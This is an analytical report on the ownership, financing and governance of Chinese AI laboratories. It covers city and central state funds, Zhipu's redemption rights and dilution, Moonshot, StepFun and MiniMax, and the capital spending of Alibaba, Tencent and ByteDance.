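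Knowledge Atlas Technology's board had nine members or proposed members when the company published an exchange notice on 19 December 2025. Liu chaired it, and three other directors were founders or executives. Three seats were for independent directors, and the remaining two went to Li Jiaqing, whom Legend Capital nominated, and Wang Meng, another non-executive director. Founders and executives therefore needed at least one outside vote for a majority, which limited their power but did not obviously favour the cities.

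The founders' stake in Zhipu has shrunk since the listing, to 29.84% by July 2026, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *PLACING OF NEW H SHARES UNDER GENERAL MANDATE* (2026). Hong Kong's listing rules treat anyone with 30% or more of the votes as a controlling shareholder, and the company now calls the founders its "single largest group of shareholders". Zhipu is still a private company in which the state has invested, but other shareholders could now outvote the founders if enough of them voted together.

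### The redemption rights and when they ended

Before the listing, investors in Zhipu had a stronger position than their share of the votes suggests, because they held the usual venture-capital rights. These included the rights to receive information, nominate directors and have their shares redeemed, as well as protection against dilution and priority if the company was wound up.

In a hypothetical redemption agreement, a city fund pays 300 million yuan for shares on condition that the company lists within three years. If the company does not list by then, the fund can demand its money back with 8% simple interest a year, a total of 372 million yuan. For the fund, the investment is partly a loan. A company like Zhipu, which had 724 million yuan of revenue in 2025 and had raised more than ten times that amount from investors, could not meet many such demands at once.

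Zhipu's investors signed an agreement on 27 June 2025 that ended these rights in two steps:

- Redemption and divestment rights ended just before the company first applied to list, on 30 June 2025. They would revive if Zhipu withdrew the application, if regulators or the exchange turned it down, or if the listing did not happen within 12 months.
- All the other special rights ended just before trading began on 8 January 2026.

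In the second half of 2025, the redemption rights were suspended, and a failed listing would have restored them. This gave the cities considerable leverage over whether Zhipu should list soon, but little over its research. Since January 2026, the cities have been ordinary shareholders, with the same rights per share as public investors.

### City money against Zhipu's losses

The 1.95 billion yuan that the five cities invested in 2025 would cover about five months of Zhipu's net loss that year, though net loss is a rough measure because it includes non-cash charges. Zhipu spent 1.59 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, and at that rate the cities' money would cover about seven months of research and development.

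This money was still important at the time. Zhipu lost about 2.96 billion yuan in 2024, had no parent company to fund it, and was on an American blacklist that made some investors wary. State-linked funds kept it going until it could list, and it might well have had to shrink without them.

The stock market then made the cities much less important as a source of funds. Zhipu's Hong Kong listing valued it at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The listing raised HK$4.9 billion after costs, including extra shares sold in February. By 30 June 2026, less than six months after listing, Zhipu had spent over 93% of that, or roughly 4 billion yuan, which is nearly as much as the eleven state-linked funds had invested since 2021.

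Zhipu's share price rose so much that it could easily raise more money. Its market value passed HK$1 trillion on 22 June (Feng, 2026, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release*). On 9 July it agreed to sell up to 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, for about HK$31.4 billion (27 billion yuan). Demand exceeded supply, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Standard's *Zhipu AI and other major tech firms raise 68 billion*. If the sale went through in full, investors paid more than six times what the state-linked funds had paid, for about 4% of the company.

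In June, Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported that Zhipu also planned to raise 15 billion yuan on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies. According to Caijing, 12 billion would go to foundation models, 2 billion to the platform through which customers use them, and 1 billion to working capital. By mid-June Zhipu had reached the last stage before a formal application, in which the regulator checks how the adviser has prepared the company. In July some media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn the filing, and the company responded in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *CLARIFICATION ANNOUNCEMENT*. The 15 billion yuan should not be counted in funding totals until the shares are issued.

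### Sold or diluted?

The state-linked funds' stakes have been diluted, and the funds have not yet been able to sell on the market. Chinese law bars everyone who owned shares before the listing from selling them for 12 months, until 8 January 2027. The six-month lock-up mentioned in The Business Times' *Zhipu said to weigh multibillion-dollar share sale in Hong Kong* (2026), which ended on 8 July 2026, is a separate limit that Hong Kong's rules set for two large early investors, Legend Capital and Meituan. The longer Chinese ban covers them too.

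The table assumes that the funds have therefore kept all their shares.

| Date | Founders' group | Identified state-linked funds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, before listing | 33.0% | 20.1% |
| 8 January 2026, after listing | 30.2% | 18.4% |
| 9 July 2026 | 29.8% | 18.1% |
| After the July share sale, if completed in full | 28.6% | 17.4% |

Shareholders were due to vote in June on issuing between 9.1 million and 38.8 million new shares for the Shanghai listing, according to Webull's *Knowledge Atlas Technology Atlas announces annual general meeting* (2026). Together with the July sale, this would reduce the state-linked funds' stake to between 16% and 17%.

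Some earlier sales were private. In August 2025 a fund carrying the name of the state-owned China Merchants group sold more than a quarter of its small stake to another fund for 20 million yuan.

Guidance funds now have a strong incentive to sell. Zhuhai's fund paid 500 million yuan for shares that were worth about HK$15 billion at the closing price on 8 July, roughly 26 times as much. These funds have fixed lives and owe money to a city treasury, so many will probably want to sell at least part of their stakes.

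The funds may have to wait to sell, however. About 58% of the eleven funds' shares are unlisted and must be converted before they can be traded on the Hong Kong exchange. A Shanghai listing would give the funds another way to sell, normally after a further lock-up. The cities therefore have a strong financial reason to support that listing, even though it would reduce their percentage stakes.

### Moonshot: private money first, central money later

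Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, received state money by a different route. Yang Zhilin and his co-founders started it in 2023 with money from private venture firms. Alibaba then became its most important backer, and reported in its accounts for the year to March 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Moonshot has since raised several more rounds, each of which will have reduced Alibaba's share unless Alibaba bought enough new stock to maintain it.

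Those early investors used an offshore structure. Investors in such a structure usually buy shares in a Cayman Islands company, which owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary in mainland China. Where Chinese law limits foreign ownership of a business, the subsidiary signs contracts with a separate Chinese company that holds the licences and whose registered owners are the founders or other Chinese nationals. The contracts give the Cayman company control of that business and its profits.

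This arrangement suits a fund that invests dollars and wants American-style preferred shares, but it is awkward for a Chinese city. A guidance fund holds yuan and needs official approval to move money abroad, and its officials would have to justify spending local budget money on shares in a Caribbean-registered company. Zhipu is a mainland company, so a city could buy its shares directly. This probably explains much of why Zhipu attracted many city funds and Moonshot at first did not.

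State-linked investors became visible at Moonshot in 2026. A vehicle of the national social security fund joined its registered shareholders in July, and the national AI fund, which Beijing set up in January 2025, reportedly led a financing of more than $3.5 billion. The presence of a state investor on the Chinese company's register suggests that Moonshot found a way to accept yuan investment onshore. Moonshot may still have its offshore structure, because a company can give onshore investors contracts that copy offshore shareholders' rights.

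The size of Moonshot's financing suggests that the central government did not buy the company. The whole round was worth about 24 billion yuan, or 40% of the national AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan of capital, so the fund is unlikely to have supplied most of it. The round also would not have given the new investors a majority stake. At a hypothetical post-deal valuation of $35 billion, for example, they would together have received 10%.

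The social security fund's investments may give it little voting power. It supplied 98% of the money in the vehicle that invested in Zhipu, but the general partner was a partnership run by Legend Capital. If the Moonshot vehicle is structured the same way, its private manager makes the decisions.

The national AI fund could have more influence than its percentage stake implies, because the investor that leads a round, whether or not it is a central government fund, usually negotiates the terms. These can include a board seat, vetoes and redemption rights. Zhipu's investors lost such rights when it listed, while Moonshot's would keep theirs for as long as the company stays private. An investor with a 3% stake and a veto in an unlisted laboratory can therefore have more say than one with a 10% stake in a listed laboratory.

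### StepFun and MiniMax

StepFun, founded in Shanghai in 2023 by the former Microsoft executive Jiang Daxin, is closer to Zhipu in its state backing. Shanghai's main state investment company and its funds joined a financing round in December 2024 alongside Tencent and private venture firms. In January 2026 StepFun announced a round of more than 5 billion yuan, with state investors from Shanghai and other cities taking part. The round was larger than the eleven funds' total investment in Zhipu by the end of 2025. At the time, StepFun had not raised any money on the stock market.

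The home city matters more for StepFun than for Zhipu. StepFun's main public backer is the government of the city where most of its staff work, so it has less room to bargain than Zhipu, which could play Hangzhou off against Chengdu. Tencent and several venture firms are also StepFun shareholders, so a large state contribution to one round is weak evidence that the state holds a majority. As an unlisted company, StepFun does not have to publish the breakdown of shareholdings that would show whether it does.

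MiniMax, also from Shanghai, is a Cayman Islands company whose best-known early backers include Alibaba, Tencent, miHoYo and venture firms such as HongShan and Hillhouse. It listed in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, a day after Zhipu, with its founder, Yan Junjie, still firmly in control. MiniMax has weighted voting rights, under which some shares carry more votes than others, so Yan's share of the votes is larger than his share of the profits. Zhipu's founders have no such rights, so their voting power falls whenever the company issues new shares.

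If a city fund bought 2% of MiniMax, it would have less than 2% of the votes on most questions, because founder shares usually carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one. If founder shares made up a fifth of a company, the founder would have about 71% of the votes and the city's 2% stake would carry about 0.7%.

### Rules on foreign capital

A US Treasury regulation that took effect in January 2025 cut off some foreign money by restricting Americans from investing in some Chinese AI companies. Zhipu's exchange notice of December 2025 refers to this regulation and rules out a public offering in the United States. However, Zhipu's July 2026 share sale was open to large American institutions. The regulation has an exception for publicly traded securities, so going public appears to have restored the access to American capital that Zhipu lost as a start-up.

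China's own published rules do not ban foreigners from owning shares in an AI developer. They work at several other points:

- The negative list, which names the industries where China restricts foreign investors, limits foreign ownership of many internet and telecoms services. This is the reason for the contracts in an offshore structure.
- A security review can stop a foreigner from gaining control of a company in sensitive technology.
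- Companies must file with China's securities regulator when they list abroad or sell new shares there, whether they are registered in Beijing or the Cayman Islands. Zhipu's July sale required such a filing.

The filing rule gives Beijing leverage over offshore start-ups because their foreign investors usually need a listing to get their money out. Regulators can make an offshore structure much less attractive by delaying the filing, without prohibiting the structure.

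It is harder to establish how far Beijing went beyond these rules in 2026, because officials can privately tell a start-up to turn down an American investor without publishing that advice. A founder who hopes to list would have good reason to follow it. Moonshot's turn towards state-linked investors could reflect such a tightening, but it could equally reflect the company's need for billions of dollars when Beijing had just created a fund with billions to spend.

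### What a small state stake lets its holder decide

China's Company Law gives shareholders in a mainland company like Zhipu more rights as their stakes grow. Shareholders with 1% of the shares, alone or together, can put a proposal to a shareholders' meeting. Those who have held 3% for 180 days can ask to inspect the accounts, and those with 10% can call a special meeting. Changes to the company's charter or capital, a merger or a break-up need two thirds of the votes cast, so anyone with more than a third of those votes can block them.

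After the July share sale, most of the city funds in Zhipu would each hold between 1% and 2%, enough to put items on the agenda but not to win a vote. Chengdu and Daxing would each hold just under 1.1%, and the larger version of the Shanghai listing would push both below 1%. The Tianjin fund would still hold enough to inspect the accounts, but its private manager would make the request.

Acting together, the seven funds with state-controlled managers would have about 10.4%, enough to call a meeting. All eleven funds would have 17.4%, enough to block a merger only if holders of fewer than about 52% of the shares voted. For all eleven to act together, Wuqing and Pudong would have to persuade their private managers, and governments that compete for the same offices would have to agree. The founders could block a merger far more easily, because their 28.6% is enough at any turnout below about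 86%.

Management and the board still make the most important decisions in a laboratory, including what to train, which chips to buy, whom to hire and whether to publish a model's weights. They can also dilute the shareholders. In the July sale, the board used a general permission to issue up to 20% more shares, so it did not need another vote.

A state investor in an unlisted laboratory may also have contractual vetoes, commonly over issuing shares, selling the company or changing its main business. An investor with such a veto could stop Moonshot from merging with a rival or moving its technology into a joint venture, but could not use the veto to force it to do either.

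## The national AI fund and other central funds

The national AI fund, which took part in Moonshot's 2026 financing, is a partnership that may invest only in AI. The central government set it up in Shanghai on 17 January 2025 with 60.06 billion yuan, according to company records compiled by the data vendor Fundable. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) reported in April that the finance ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) had jointly established the fund.

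### A fund inside the chip fund

Almost all of the national AI fund's money came from another state fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. China created the Big Fund in 2014 to build up its chip industry and has raised money for it in three phases. The third phase, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan. It put 60 billion of that into the AI fund as the only limited partner, according to the trade commentary 战投观察's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

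A South China Morning Post report carried by The Star describes the AI fund as a joint venture between the chip fund and the AI fund's state-backed manager, Guozhi Investment. Guozhi must therefore have supplied the remaining 60 million yuan, or 0.1%, but it votes all the fund's shares, as the Xiamen fund's managers do.

*China is 'doubling down' on local chip development* (Lim, 2024) reports that the finance ministry holds the largest stake in the chip fund's third phase, alongside state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments. Because the backers are state-linked at every level, the state indirectly owns close to the full 1% when the national AI fund buys 1% of a company. Some of that share belongs to banks and local investors, so the AI fund's money does not come only from the central government.

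AI developers are among the chip industry's most important customers, which helps explain why a chip fund would pay for AI investments. The government created the AI fund days after the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips. A state investor that owns part of both a chip designer and a model developer has a reason to bring them together.

Guozhi formally decides what to buy. It is unclear how much say the two ministries have in practice. Under Document No. 1, government departments should not interfere in particular deals. But an industry ministry official, Zhang Jianhua, presented the fund's plans at a conference in Shenzhen in 2025 and promised more support for companies there. He said the fund would invest throughout the AI supply chain, in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and singled out robots and other machines that act in the physical world.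 Guozhi also answers to only one limited partner, the chip fund, which probably has more informal influence than a city has in a fund with ten investors.

The fund has a 13-year life, so it will normally have to sell its holdings by early 2038.

### What the fund has bought

On 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, who heads the industry ministry's science and technology department, said the fund had invested in a batch of good projects. He did not name the companies or give the amounts.

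战投观察 found ten of the fund's investments in company registers and about 16 after adding news reports. The disclosed amounts came to about 5.4 billion yuan, or 9% of the fund. In *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), the financial news site Caixin (财新网) counted only three disclosed direct investments, in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling. The fund's full total is higher, because company registers also show at least two purchases of shares in chip designers.

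The table shows how well other evidence supports the main holdings.

| Company | Business | Reported investment | Support beyond the tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Language models | About 980 million yuan for 0.28% | 财新网 gives the same amount |
| Kling | Video models | 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% | Filing by its parent company, Kuaishou |
| Moonshot | Language models | Part of a round of over $3.5 billion | 财新网 confirms that the fund took part, but not that it led |
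| Deep Robotics | Robots | 3.81% | Fundable lists the holding without its size |
| iFlytek | Speech and language models | 0.80% | None found |
| Chaitin | Cybersecurity | 8.95% | None found |

The two chip designers are much smaller. GMT8 Press' *National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund invests in chip research and development* (2026) reports that the fund became a shareholder of a company developing chips for self-driving cars, whose registered capital rose from 18.717 million to 19.199 million yuan. If the fund bought all of the new capital and nothing else, it owns about 2.5%. In July 2026, National Business Daily reported a similar change at the Beijing chip designer 艾捷科芯, where the same calculation gives about 2.4%. Registered capital can be far below what investors pay for their shares, so it helps estimate the fund's stake but not how much the fund paid.

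The DeepSeek figures are consistent with each other. 财新网 puts the company's value after its first funding round at 350 billion yuan, and 980 million yuan is 0.28% of that. The iFlytek stake is less certain because it comes only from 战投观察's tally.

### The Kling deal

Kling provides the best view of the fund's terms, because its parent is listed in Hong Kong and had to disclose the deal. Kuaishou, a short-video company, spun off Kling, its video-generation business, and brought in outside investors. According to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026), which draws on Kuaishou's filing, the fund agreed to pay 1.4 billion yuan for about 1.14% of Kling's mainland company. That price implies a value for the whole company of:

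1.4 billion ÷ 0.0114 = about 123 billion yuan

Another new investor, Charoen Pokphand Robot, agreed to pay 131.45 million yuan for about 0.11%. This implies a value of about 120 billion yuan, the same price allowing for rounding. Both investors received redemption rights.

The fund therefore seems to have paid the same price as other investors and received the same protection. TechNode mentions no board seat or veto. The full contract may contain other terms, but the reported ones look like those of an ordinary late-stage investor. They also show that central funds can ask for redemption rights, as local funds do.

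### Slow, or small on purpose?

战投观察 describes the national AI fund as the slowest investor of the three central funds it compares, despite having the most money. Spending 9% of a fund in 21 months is slow, because a long-lived fund normally buys in its early years and sells in its later ones. A separate 51 billion yuan fund for central state-owned companies has five years to invest and another eight to manage and sell its holdings, with a possible two-year extension. On a five-year schedule, the national AI fund would have invested about 21 billion yuan by October 2026.

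The 5.4 billion yuan is probably too low because it excludes the fund's investment in Moonshot. 战投观察 gives the size of Moonshot's whole round but not the fund's share. If the fund supplied a quarter, or about 6 billion yuan, its total spending would roughly double to 11 billion yuan, which is still about half of what a five-year schedule implies.

The national AI fund looks less slow by number of deals. Its 16 investments work out at about nine a year, which is fairly normal. The China Internet Investment Fund has averaged about ten a year since 2017, and China Mobile's fund at least twelve since 2022. But the national AI fund's known investments have used little of its money.

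The chip fund's history may be one reason for caution. In 2022 China's anti-corruption agency announced investigations into the fund's head and the chief executive of its management company, and prosecutors later charged the chief executive with bribery, Lim reports. Guozhi is a different manager, but its staff have good reason to document every decision. There is no direct evidence that such caution has delayed any deals.

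Alternatively, the government may have wanted small stakes to show official approval and gain some influence over the companies. DeepSeek is the best evidence for this. The Information reported that DeepSeek's first round, which closed in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan, and that its founder had planned to make the largest contribution himself. The fund's 980 million yuan was less than 2% of the round, so DeepSeek hardly needed it. The purchase also fits poorly with the fund's original description as a source of early-stage investment. The parties probably wanted something besides the money, such as a visible link between DeepSeek and the central government.

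Some Chinese commentary supports this view. Cheng (2026), in *State-backed investors eye nation's top AI startups*, describes the arrival of state investors as a strategic national move towards technological self-sufficiency. The article appeared in China Daily, a state newspaper, so it is better evidence of how officials want people to see these investments than of Guozhi's motives. In a version of the story that BCCCI reposted, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences says that state-backed investors also bring access to computing power, data and industrial contacts. A laboratory with plenty of cash might still accept a small state shareholder to get this help.

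The signalling theory has problems, though. If officials wanted to advertise their approval, the October press conference was an obvious place to name DeepSeek and Moonshot, and Wei did not. Officials may prefer a quieter signal that Chinese banks and customers will notice and foreign governments might not. But then it is hard to say what evidence would count against the theory. Evidence of an actual board seat for the fund is weaker still, since neither 财新网 nor TechNode reports one.

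Normal diversification explains most of the small stakes. The fund spent about 1 billion yuan on DeepSeek and 1.4 billion on Kling, or 1.6% and 2.3% of its capital. Investments of that size would give it roughly 40 to 60 holdings. Its ownership stakes in these companies are small because the companies are so valuable. The fund appears to own larger shares of smaller companies, such as 8.95% of Chaitin.

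The evidence suggests that the fund spent its money slowly and spread it widely. Signalling may explain why it chose DeepSeek, but it isn't needed to explain why the fund bought only 0.28%. The founder may also have refused to sell it a larger stake.

### Three other central funds

Several other central government funds invest in AI. They differ in who runs them and which kinds of company they can invest in. The figures for the first two funds in the table are from 战投观察, as of October 2026.

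| Fund | Sponsor | Size | Purpose | AI holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund, 2017 | The internet regulator and the finance ministry | 100 billion yuan planned, 30.1 billion paid in | Internet and related technology, with AI one of seven fields | At least 36 of 100 companies |
| China Mobile's fund, 2022 | China Mobile | 26 billion yuan | Technology that China Mobile and its suppliers need | About 43 of 58 investments, including quantum computing and robots |
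| National venture capital guidance fund, launched December 2025 | The planning agency and the finance ministry | 100 billion yuan of central money, with a target of 1 trillion in total | Young companies in many technologies | Held mainly through other funds |

The China Internet Investment Fund has the longest record. Its AI holdings include 13 companies in chips and computing, nine in robotics and six that develop large models. The six include the well-known start-ups ModelBest and Shengshu but none of the leading developers. The fund led a 600 million yuan financing of the speech-technology company Unisound in 2018 and kept its stake until the company listed in Hong Kong in June 2025. In all, 36 of the fund's companies have gone public, while none of the national AI fund's has yet.

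China Mobile's fund behaves more like a corporate buyer. In April 2025 China Mobile announced an AI alliance of 21 companies, all of which the fund had backed. Six worked on computing power, four on models and eleven on applications. The fund also made nine investments in quantum technology, covering most of the main ways of building a quantum computer. One of these companies already supplied China Mobile's cloud business, and the two began joint research after the investment. This gives China Mobile influence beyond its shareholding, because a start-up may worry more about losing its biggest customer than about being outvoted.

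The funds' holdings overlap. All three funds that 战投观察 compares own shares in the robot maker Galbot, and both the national AI fund and China Mobile's fund have invested in iFlytek. Beijing tells local governments not to set up duplicate funds, but its own agencies and companies back some of the same businesses. The overlap does not show that the funds coordinate, because they may all be seeking shares in the same few promising companies.

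### The venture fund announced in March 2025

The national venture capital guidance fund is separate from the national AI fund, though the two are easy to confuse. When the planning agency's chairman announced the guidance fund in March 2025, it was expected to attract about $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private companies, according to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*. AI is only one of its fields, and Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025) also mentions semiconductors and biotechnology.

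The fund officially opened on 26 December 2025 with three regional funds, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, according to Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025). The regional funds invest in smaller funds and also buy shares in companies directly. GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) put their registered contributions a few days before the launch at 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in total. At the launch, state media described each regional fund as having more than 50 billion yuan. Further investors may have promised money that was not yet registered, especially for the Beijing-area fund, which was more than 20 billion short of that figure.

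By July 2026 the plan was for the three regions to set up more than 600 smaller funds, Yao reported in National Business Daily. The manager of the Beijing-area fund had just reached preliminary agreements with nine fund managers at an event in Tianjin, but such agreements do not yet put money into companies. In November an official of the planning agency was still describing how the fund would focus on young companies in "future industries", according to the technology news site TMTPost.

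The fund's rules keep it from investing in the leading laboratories. At least 70% of its money must go to seed and early-stage companies, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). Particle.news' *China Launches Three Hard-Tech VC Funds Under New National Guidance Program* reports that the regional funds target start-ups worth less than 500 million yuan and can invest at most 50 million yuan in each. DeepSeek's first outside investors valued it at 700 times the 500 million yuan limit, so the fund has no realistic way to invest in it, though it could help start a similar company.

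Central state-owned companies have their own investment vehicle, the 51 billion yuan fund with the five-year investment period. It is part of a programme run by the agency that supervises these companies, and its manager, China Reform Holdings, planned to contribute about 15 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Oct. 31)* (2025). Its targets include AI, aerospace and quantum technology. In June 2026 the fund joined China Telecom and others in setting up a separate AI industry fund, Securities Times reported.

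### What 60 billion yuan can buy

In October 2026 DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. The national AI fund's entire capital, which has to last for years and cover the whole industry, equals 57% of that round. Adding the money paid into the China Internet Investment Fund and all of China Mobile's fund brings the total to about 116 billion yuan, or 10% more than DeepSeek raised. Those two funds have already spent much of their money.

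The national AI fund could not buy control of the most valuable developers. At the prices investors paid in mid-2026, all of its money would have bought about 17% of DeepSeek, a quarter of Moonshot or just under half of Kling, and only if the company had agreed to sell that many shares.

The fund can easily afford small stakes in all three companies, since 1% of each would have cost about 7 billion yuan in total at the same prices. It can also make a large difference to a young chip designer or robot maker, for which 50 million yuan may pay for a year or more of work. Central funds of this size can help build the industry around the leading laboratories, while the laboratories raise most of their money elsewhere.

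These limits apply to the existing funds, not to the Chinese state as a whole. The third phase of the chip fund alone raised more than three times as much as DeepSeek did in October. The finance ministry and the state banks could put together a much larger AI fund if the leadership wanted one, as they have done for chips.

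## Laboratories inside large private technology companies

Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan (whose models are now called Hy) and ByteDance's Seed are research teams inside companies that earn money from online shopping, games and advertising. Investors can buy shares only in the parent companies, not in the laboratories. Each parent hires the researchers, buys the chips and covers the losses, and the laboratory trains its models in the parent's data centres.

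### How a parent pays for a laboratory

Alibaba's accounts are the most detailed. In August 2026 the company announced that it had merged its model laboratories, the Qwen consumer app and the QwenWork office software into one division. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports that the division took in 4.4 billion yuan between July and September and lost 10.5 billion. Its costs were therefore about 14.9 billion yuan, and four such quarters would cost roughly 60 billion, the size of the national AI fund.

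Yicai reported that Alibaba's e-commerce business made 38.9 billion yuan in the same quarter by the same measure of profit. Those profits in effect fund Qwen. Zhipu lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025 and had to find investors to cover the loss.

The parent can also reorganise the laboratory as it likes because Qwen has no outside shareholders, whereas a start-up might need its investors' consent. In May, Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2026 Annual Report* (2026) listed the models and apps under a unit called the Alibaba Token Hub Business Group. Three months later, the company was reporting them under the new division.

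Tencent's cash-generating core businesses also fund its AI investment, its founder and chief executive, Ma Huateng, said in March, as quoted in AFP's *Tencent ramps up AI investment amid strong gaming-led revenue growth* (2026). Its new AI products, including the Hy models and the WorkBuddy office assistant, reduced its operating profit by about 15.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026). The company still made an operating profit of 68.1 billion yuan.

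By late 2026, Alibaba's and Tencent's profits no longer covered all their spending. Alibaba spent 34.5 billion yuan more than its cash income in the third quarter. In August it sold new shares to pay for AI, raising HK$80 billion (about 69 billion yuan), more than the national AI fund's entire capital. Tencent's cash shortfall was 69.1 billion yuan, but it would have had a surplus if it had not prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing power.

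ByteDance's net profit for the first half of 2026 was about $20 billion, slightly less than a year earlier, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In September it lined up a bank loan of $29.6 billion, after asking for $20 billion and finding that banks wanted to lend more. 丁 (2026), in *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？*, names Citigroup and JPMorgan as the coordinating banks. Outside money therefore reaches these laboratories through the parent company. The lenders have a claim on ByteDance as a whole but no particular say over Seed.

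### Spending compared with the national AI fund

The table compares the parent companies' capital spending (money for long-lived assets such as servers and data centres) with the national AI fund's 60.06 billion yuan.

| Parent | Period | Capital spending (billion yuan) | Multiple of the fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | October 2024 to September 2025 | About 120 | 2.0 |
| Alibaba | April to September 2026 | 118.2 | 2.0 |
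| Tencent | January to September 2026 | 166.2 | 2.8 |
| ByteDance | 2026, highest figure under discussion | About 470 | 7.8 |

Alibaba's figure for the first period came from its finance chief and covers only AI and cloud infrastructure. The company then spent about as much in six months of 2026 as in that whole year. ByteDance's figure is the least certain because it comes from a Bloomberg report that the company was discussing a budget of up to $70 billion, more than double its 2025 spending.

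Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan on capital investment in the third quarter, according to 李 (2026), in *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？*. At that rate, it would spend the equivalent of the national AI fund in 68 days, and the equivalent of the fund's 5.4 billion yuan of disclosed investments in about six. The quarter was unusual, however, with capital spending more than six times the roughly 13 billion yuan of a year earlier.

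These sums are not laboratory budgets. Tencent's definition of capital spending includes offices and land, and all three companies rent computing power to other businesses. The figures also leave out researchers' salaries. But the laboratories can use these data centres, while a start-up would have to rent capacity or build its own.

### How good the models are

Each company publishes a different measure of success, so their claims cannot be used to rank the three laboratories. Tencent released Hy4 in November 2026. According to Tencent's third-quarter results announcement, the model ranked first among Chinese models on Agent Arena, a public leaderboard for AI agents, as of 6 November. That is a single day's result on one leaderboard, which Tencent chose to cite. The earlier Hy3 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, but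 heavy use there can reflect a low price as much as quality.

Securities Times reported that Alibaba's latest base model, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A model's size does not establish how it ranks against others. In 阿里巴巴's *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026), Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, places the company's recent models in the "first tier". ByteDance's strengths are its Doubao chatbot, one of the most widely used AI apps in China, and its Seedance video generator, which 凤凰网科技's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) counts among the world's leading ones.

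### Who owns the parents

| Parent | Legal home and listing | Main owners | Source of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands; New York and Hong Kong | Widely spread public shareholders | A partnership of senior managers nominates directors |
| Tencent | Cayman Islands; Hong Kong | Prosus 22.60%, Ma Huateng 8.85% (June 2026) | Management, with two directors from Prosus's group |
| ByteDance | Cayman Islands; unlisted | Global investors about 60%, founders and staff about 20% each (2023) | Its founder, Zhang Yiming |
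| Baidu | Cayman Islands; New York and Hong Kong | Public shareholders and its founder, Robin Li | Li's shares, with ten votes each |
| Huawei | Shenzhen; unlisted | Employees, through a trade union committee | Employee representatives and senior managers |

An investor could own 60% of Alibaba's shares and still have only a minority of the board. Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* explains that each share has one vote, but that Hong Kong's exchange treats the Alibaba Partnership's special rights to nominate directors as a form of weighted voting. The partnership can nominate a simple majority of the board. If shareholders reject one of its candidates, it can appoint somebody else until the next annual meeting. Changing these rules takes 95% of the votes at a shareholders' meeting.

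According to Tencent's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), the company's largest shareholder is a Dutch subsidiary of Prosus, an investment company controlled by the South African group Naspers. Two of Tencent's eight directors come from that group, and one of them, Charles Searle, sits on the audit, investment and nomination committees. Ma is the only executive on the board. The report lists no other outside holder at or above 5%, the level at which Hong Kong requires disclosure. Some state-linked investors probably own smaller stakes, since mainland investors can buy Tencent shares through a trading link with Hong Kong.

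ByteDance does not publish a shareholder register, so the table uses the percentages that TikTok's chief executive gave the US Congress in March 2023. ByteDance's share buybacks since then may have changed them. The company's outside investors include the American firms Susquehanna, General Atlantic and Carlyle.

Baidu, which makes the Ernie models, follows the same pattern on a smaller scale. Huawei differs from the other four companies because it has no foreign shareholders, and it is the hardest of the five to classify as private or state-owned. It makes the Pangu models and the Ascend chips on which other Chinese laboratories train, and it spent 179.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2024, mostly on other products and research. Its employees hold "virtual" shares, which are contractual claims on profit, while the union committee holds nearly all the legal shares. Christopher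 Balding and Donald Clarke argued in 2019 that Huawei might be effectively state-owned if this committee works like an ordinary Chinese union, because such unions answer to an official hierarchy. Huawei replied that the committee is only a vehicle for the employees' shares.

### Why guidance funds have little to offer

City investments are very small compared with the capital spending of large technology companies. The 500 million yuan that Zhuhai put into Zhipu equals about 14 hours of Tencent's third-quarter capital spending.

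The laboratories' legal form also makes it hard for guidance funds to invest in them. Qwen and Hunyuan have no shares of their own to sell, so a fund would have to buy shares in Alibaba or Tencent, and the finance ministry's 2015 rules barred government funds from investing in shares on the stock market. Even if a city got around this rule, it could not realistically demand a local investment ratio from Tencent.

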